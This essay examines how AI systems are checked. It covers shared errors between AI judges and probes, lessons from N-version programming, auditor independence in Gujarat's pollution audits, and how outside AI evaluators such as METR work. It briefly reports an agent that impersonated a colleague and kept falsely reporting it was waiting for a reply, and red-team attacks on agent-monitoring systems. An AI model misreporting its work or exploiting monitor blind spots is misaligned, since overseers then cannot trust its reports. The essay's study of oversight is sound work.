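Automated teams are much easier to test on controls. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent carried out 896 investigations with each set of tools. Taylor and colleagues' human auditors spent an average of 32 hours on each model in the first phase, and at that pace 896 investigations would have taken them almost 29,000 hours. People would also remember what they had found in earlier models, whereas an AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the others. The success rates in the two studies don't show whether people or AI agents are better auditors, because the studies used different flaws, models and scoring.

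AI agents have made especially rapid progress in hacking. In AISI's test, the Astra models received only a goal, then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Thesis9 points out that some news reports compared breaking into a network with building one when they contrasted the model's five-hour run with the five months AISI needed to build the network. A fair comparison would give human hackers the same task.

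Many harms are harder to recognise than a network break-in, which an attacker can easily confirm, and people still decide which harms an automated team looks for. Petri's standard instructions focus on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many about sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues think this limited what their agent could learn from its conversations. If the instructions mention only sabotage, thousands of extra runs may never reveal that a chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it.

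## Shared errors between checkers

A developer who doesn't fully trust one checker can add another, such as a second red team or an AI judge from a different company. The second checker helps only when it flags faulty items that the first one passes. The number of such items depends on both checkers' error rates and on how much their errors overlap.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two false acceptance rates. Let ρ be the correlation between the checkers' errors on faulty items, which is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this formula for the share of faulty items that both accept:

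share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the checkers accept 10% and 5% of faulty items and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. If the weaker checker repeats every mistake of the better one, both accept 5%, and adding the weaker one catches no more faulty items. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%, so the weaker checker catches only about half of what the better one missed.

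The two error rates alone therefore leave a tenfold range of results. People can find out where a pair of checkers falls in that range by giving both the same known-bad items and counting how many both miss. With 200 items, an independent pair would share one miss on average, and a pair with a correlation of 0.3 would share about five.

### Why separately built checkers fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a system runs them side by side and uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that the programs' errors would be independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why using separate teams isn't enough to ensure this, and its argument applies to any kind of checker.

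Let *d* be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. The average failure rate of a program is the mean of *d*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on a given input with probability *d*², so over all inputs

share on which both fail = mean of *d*² = (mean of *d*)² + variance of *d*

Two programs written separately will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

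If two programs each have a 50% chance of failing on the same tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest, each has an overall failure rate of 5%. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%. The failures are independent on any particular input. But once one program has failed, the input must be from the difficult tenth, so the other program's chance of failing is 50% instead of 5%.

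Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how differences in difficulty between inputs affect majority voting. In one of their examples, single programs fail on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the designers want a majority vote that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but with a plausible spread of difficulty it takes seventeen. On very hard inputs, voting can even increase the chance of failure. If each program has a 60% chance of failing on some input, the majority of nine programs has a 73% chance, and a larger panel would be even more likely to fail.

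### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

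Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. By chance, fewer than one shared failure would be expected. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

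Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students objected that the student programs were small and that Knight and Leveson had not followed a rigorous development process. They said their own experiments had used better methods and found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that finding few identical faults does not show that programs fail independently, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also pointed out that the group's latest specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which would have made the programs more alike.

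The critics were right that students and a program of a few hundred lines are a narrow basis for conclusions about aircraft software, and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other programs. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, from a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics took part in that study, and the critics offered no measurements that supported independence.

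Voting still reduced failures considerably. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 0.004%. Groups of three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed on only about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. By the zero-failure bound, showing that two programs fail together on fewer than one in a billion inputs would take about three billion tests without a shared failure.

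The cost of writing everything several times used to hold back N-version programming. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again. Whether it works will depend on how similar the models' mistakes are.

### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

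Random guessing is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people who make mistakes would often choose it too. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers, as one would expect. But more accurate models also agreed on more wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture.

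Shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges scored models weaker than themselves too high, especially models from their own company, and scored stronger models too low.

Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and grades other models by whether their answers match its own. A weaker model gets 600 right, including 40 that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 160. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge credits 96 wrong answers and rejects 40 correct ones, and the model scores 65.6% instead of 60%. A stronger model gets 900 right, including 130 that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 70. At the same 60% rate, the judge credits 42 wrong answers and rejects 130 correct ones, and the model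 scores 81.2% instead of 90%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models decide for themselves whether written answers were correct. The answers came from 39 models responding to 8,707 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They measured how similar two models are with a statistic that works like kappa. It is 0 if the models agree only as often as their accuracy explains, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even with accuracy held constant. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

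Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the question, so little of the trend comes from better models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong. The study doesn't establish the cause, and its models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, an AI judge is now less likely to catch another model's mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

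### How many votes a panel is worth

Some developers use a panel of AI judges and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people for each pair.

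If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

This formula comes from survey statistics, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of *k* correlated votes. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

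The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with Kohli's prediction for independent judges. The second and third tasks also use sentences, and in the last one the judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
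| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was barely better than its best member on the first task and worse on the other three. A panel may still protect a team from picking a bad judge, because the team can't know which judge is best without trusted labels. Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges agreed on the first task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

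Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and having the judges reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the first task. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same items. The two judges with the most similar errors came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

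Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would be that some sentences are hard for every model. Kohli tested a version of this by sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them, but this accounted for only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. The result suggests that the sentences that mislead language models are often ones that people don't find ambiguous, so a team can't easily use human disagreement to predict where a panel will fail. It doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which difficulty means difficulty for the checkers in question.

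People seem to do better, since ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sentence tasks. But this comparison favours people. Kohli had no records of individual annotators, so he simulated them by drawing labels at random from each item's pooled answers. The reference answer was also the majority answer of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

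### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues asked whether choosing the second checker from a different model family reduces shared errors. They tested 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, drawn from 15 openly available models in five families and five datasets of true and false claims. For the main comparison they used probes instead of the models' written verdicts. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to recognise true claims from a model's internal activity.

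With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families. Yet the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only a little lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the share both accepted was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

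The formula for joint errors shows why the effect was so small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% by chance alone. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points and one of 0.26 adds 4.2, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors by only 1.6 points. In the experiment, some of the models without a relative in the study were also less accurate than average, which put the mixed pairs at a disadvantage.

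Probes shared fewer errors than written verdicts did. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the two methods to accept the same number of claims, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written verdicts, while pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

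All of these claims came from existing datasets. A model that checks text written by another model might share more of its errors, because the text would contain the kinds of mistakes that models tend to accept as correct.

### Proving shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two checkers share errors when nobody knows the right answers. They give both checkers pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have made the same error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the share of false claims that both accept. Disagreement between two checkers proves only that one of them is wrong.

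In an example from the paper, two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The bound is then 6%, although the real figure is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That verdict is consistent, and without labels it looks the same as a correct one.

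The bound can therefore miss most shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues removed the models' general tendency to answer yes, the bound detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those made by probes. Training a checker never to contradict itself would drive the bound towards zero even if the checker made as many shared errors as before.

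The method gives no useful upper bound on shared errors. If two checkers both accept one claim in each pair and reject the other, they could be right every time or wrong every time. A low value is therefore no reason to trust the checkers, although a high one is a good reason to distrust them. The method also depends on well-formed pairs. If an automatic generator produces two claims that are both true, checkers that correctly accept both will seem to share an error.

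### Where independent errors come from

Using checkers from different authors, companies or model families reduces shared errors less than people expect. Giving the checkers different evidence or methods can reduce them more, because it can change which items are hard for each checker.

Suppose 20 of 100 faulty programs contain a confident comment that wrongly describes the code. An AI judge that reads the code misses the faults in ten of those 20 programs and catches all the others. A second judge from another company has the same weakness and also misses ten, five of which the first judge missed too. A test run that misses a tenth of all faults, regardless of the comments, is as accurate as the second judge. But only one of its ten misses is also missed by the first judge, so using the test run instead of the second judge leaves one fault undetected rather than five.

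Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller modeled this mathematically in 1989. If each input has difficulty *d*₁ for one method and *d*₂ for another, the share of inputs on which both fail equals the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of *d*₁ and *d*₂. When the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the two methods then fail together less often than independent ones would. This is impossible on average for programs drawn from the same population.

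*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles, as the biologists' two microscopes were. It also describes a cheaper method, running the same program again on a slightly altered input. In a test on Knight and Leveson's programs, the chance that a program would fail again on the altered input ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. Repetition with small changes can avoid a fault that only a few exact values trigger, but it does little about a fault caused by a mistaken idea.

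For AI agents, different evidence often means looking at what happened instead of at the agent's account of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to get a file location from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A second model that read only those reports would probably have found them reasonable, but checking who received the message would have exposed the mistake.

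Wang and colleagues judge that independent checks of this kind could have reached most of the failures, but they didn't run any. A single AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, so its own errors may have affected the figures. Because they studied only failed runs, the results don't show how often the checks would raise false alarms about successful ones.

A test that looks independent can still share its source of error with the thing it tests. If an AI model misreads a requirement and then writes both the program and its tests, the program will pass. People therefore have to identify what both checks depend on, such as a specification, a standard or a set of training labels, and test it separately.

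### Whether accuracy or diversity is worth more

The answer depends on how accurate the checkers already are. The next table applies the formula for joint errors to two equally accurate checkers, using the two correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured.

| Each checker accepts | Both accept, ρ = 0.36 | Both accept, ρ = 0.26 | Both accept, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of faulty items | 9.8% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
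| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.01% |

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, halving their error rates helps about as much as making their errors fully independent. Since full independence is rarely achievable, a developer with weak checkers should usually improve their accuracy first. For very good checkers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the correlation between their errors. If each misses 1% of faults, halving that rate would only reduce the share of faults that both miss from 0.37% to 0.18%, while independence would reduce it to 0.01%.

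A less accurate second checker can therefore be a better choice than a more accurate one. Suppose the first checker misses 5% of faults. If the second also misses 5%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, about 4.1% of faults escape both. If the second misses 20% but its misses are independent of the first's, only 1% escape both. The two instruments whose warnings Perkin-Elmer dismissed were less accurate than its main one, but they didn't depend on the misplaced lens.

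This holds when people investigate every item that either checker flags, including both checkers' false alarms. In a majority vote, weak judges can outvote a good one. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made it more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

Making checkers more accurate can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs that developers debug over time. If two programs have passed the same tests, the faults that remain in both are ones those tests can't detect. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. Two AI judges trained on the same human labels could likewise both learn any mistakes in those labels.

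Diversity can also weaken other safeguards. Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the programming teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers. Boeing considered those conversations an important protection against mistakes in the requirements, which could have led every team to make the same error.

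## Who chooses and pays the checker

Two checkers can use different methods, make unrelated mistakes and still both pass a faulty product because its manufacturer pays them and they want to keep the work. Hiring a third on the same terms wouldn't help much, since all three have a reason to err in the same direction. A checker has independence of interest if it gains nothing from giving one verdict instead of another. It can still lack independence of error, as when a laboratory with no stake in the result uses the same flawed method as the laboratory it checks.

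### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The experiment changed the auditing arrangement for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

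| | Usual system (240 plants) | Treatment group (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Second measurement | None that auditors expected | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

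Engineering colleges took the second measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The colleges audited only plants of a different class, so they had no customers to win or lose among the plants in the study. They used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so the comparison could expose false reporting but not a fault in the method they shared.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures. Audit prices support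 this conclusion, because a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying.

The next table covers all eight pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors | Colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Treatment group | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Measured against the colleges' readings, auditors under the usual system had a false acceptance rate of at least 65% (28.8 of the 44.3 percentage points of readings that were over the limit).

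Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Lack of skill or equipment therefore can't explain most of the false reports.

The treatment plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and there was no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.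 The fall in pollution is a less secure result than the one about reporting, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which change did the work

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. The pollution levels that treatment auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants that year, and an auditor may be more honest on a first visit than after getting to know the managers.

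The second measurements probably mattered too. Late in the experiment, firms whose readings had recently been repeated became more accurate at plants under the usual system, where they could not earn a bonus. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The changes seem to have depended on each other. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could take the money and still invent the readings. With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it got. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements. Random assignment and fixed pay removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, and the repeats made lying risky. If each visit has a 20% chance of a repeat, and an auditor invents the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a college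 will re-measure at least one.

Gujarat's old system already had safeguards on paper, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation, according to the page *ISO/IEC 17025* from ANAB, a US accreditation body. *Laboratory accreditation*, from its British counterpart UKAS, lists factors in competence, including trained staff, calibrated equipment, valid methods, proper sampling, measurements traceable to national standards and accurate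 records. Assessors visit the laboratory, which must also keep taking part in proficiency tests.

The assessors need to understand both the standard and the tests. Lab Manager's *Laboratory accreditation* warns that following the standard blindly doesn't inspire confidence in a laboratory's results.

According to the *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communiqué (ISO/IEC 17025)*, an accredited laboratory meets the requirements "necessary for it to consistently deliver technically valid test results". Accreditation doesn't guarantee any particular result. A factory can send an accredited laboratory a bottle of unusually clean water, and the laboratory will correctly report that the water is clean. The customer also normally chooses the laboratory and pays the bill. The Gujarat auditors held a state certificate instead of this accreditation, but their record shows why competence isn't enough, since the same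 firms could report accurately when they had reason to.

### Who evaluates AI models, and on whose terms

AI developers mostly decide who gets to examine their unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviews how outside evaluation worked at the end of 2025. Taking part was voluntary, and evaluators worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Most had only the access that any customer has. Those given access before a release usually had a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and rarely saw training data or the model's internal workings. Some companies didn't name their evaluators. The field probably employed only a few hundred people full-time.

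METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has gone further than most to avoid financial conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Most of its funding comes from other donations, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

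METR still needs the companies' permission to see what they haven't released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were about DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how this dependence affected it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the material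 was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Until it approved the use of its information, any company could also withdraw without the public knowing. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the findings. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

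None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR stands by them. It has also published findings that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. AI evaluation lacks a measurement like the one in Gujarat, in which a second team with no relationship to protect repeats a random sample of the work.

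In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report among the first AI audits, at the lowest of the four levels they propose.

### Proposals for AI auditors

The four levels differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

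| Level | Time and access | Safeguards for independence | What could still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; testing through an interface, some private documents | Disclosure of conflicts | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, company records, staff interviews | Waiting periods for people changing sides, income from several clients | Faults in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
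| 3 | Years; full access | Payment from someone other than the company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; inspection of hardware and sites | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for leading AI developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now. Levels 1 and 2 would still allow the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, because the requirement that someone other than the audited company pay starts at level 3. They recognise the danger and call for urgent research on alternatives, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but don't choose among them. Several of them work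 for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from an auditing requirement.

In *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI focuses on making evaluation a profession. It recommends an agreed set of skills, regular tests of competence, public registers of members, and complaints procedures that can lead to removal from the register. It also wants professional bodies to review members' work and publish disciplinary decisions. Governments are working on standards too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the UK and the US, says in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) that outside evaluators are crucial to trust in advanced AI.

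Registers and disciplinary powers would help keep out incompetent evaluators. They are weaker against biased ones, as certificates and threats of removal were in Gujarat, unless somebody repeats enough of the work to catch the bias. Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to that, an "auditor of auditors" like the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation.

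Random assignment would be harder to copy because AI evaluators are few and often specialise in one risk, such as biological weapons or deception, while Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same standard measurements. Even so, drawing one of three qualified teams by lot would stop a company from picking the most lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would suit AI companies. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model if the company kept that version available.

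### What separation costs

Developers know far more about their models than any outsider, and they have more staff and computing power to test them. An outsider who can only type questions into a finished product may miss a dangerous ability that an engineer with the training records would find quickly. But the developer also wants to release the model on time. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

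Bringing outsiders into the company gives them some of the insiders' knowledge but creates new risks. Developers have to worry about leaks, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and the use of codenames for unreleased models. The worry is reasonable, because attackers stole a METR access key in 2026, though the key worked only for public models and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

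Strict rules also shrink an already small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. This compromise seems sensible if the audit report names those employees and describes their work.

A level 2 audit also takes months, and the developer may change the model before it ends. In Gujarat, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where a delay could hold back a useful product or prevent a serious accident.

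Governments could choose and pay the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The companies could then not dismiss an evaluator or cut the visit short. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. A government may also have its own interests, such as keeping its country's companies ahead of foreign rivals.

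## How well AI judges measure what they are asked to measure

Qualified evaluators are scarce and a thorough audit takes months, so developers leave much everyday grading to AI judges. A judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions, a question and an answer. The model writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts the verdict from the text.

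A hospital grading a chatbot's answers about chest pain could have an AI judge score each answer from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two. A comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is any good, and the order of the answers may affect the judge's choice. Scoring each answer separately avoids both problems, but some judges hardly vary their scores. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models on replies to hateful posts, and many of the models gave every reply the same score.

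The instructions usually include a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. A rubric can be a checklist with items such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance". The hospital could also give the judge a reference answer written by a cardiologist. Comparing two texts takes less medical knowledge than grading one from scratch, but the judge may reject a good answer that differs from the reference, and it will probably repeat any mistake the cardiologist made. Developers also train judges that output only a number. Such a judge is called a reward model when its numbers guide the training of another model.

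AI judges became popular after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023. People and language models compared the same pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended questions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts that strong judges matched the human preference over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But agreement guarantees little about accuracy, so it makes sense to test judges the way chemists test an assay.

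### Judging the same answer again

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges repeatedly on 29 questions at a temperature of 1, and their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%.

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes exam questions and has an AI judge pass or fail them. When the judge saw 2,778 of the questions again, its verdict changed for only 2.6% to 6.6% of them, depending on the type of question. The pass rate of a batch moved by 1.8 percentage points on average, and by 8 points in one batch of 50. A developer who sees a one-point improvement after a single run therefore can't tell whether the questions got better.

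Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. Sixteen of them judged the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders. Swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set of tasks in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

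Verdicts that flip when the two answers are swapped can favour either position. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs and is consistent on the rest, it will choose the first answer 60% of the time, a position bias of 10 points above an even split. If it picks the first answer on 10% of pairs and the second on another 10%, just as many verdicts flip, but the bias is zero. Norman and colleagues measured biases from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge they tested, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, because it favoured the same position every time.

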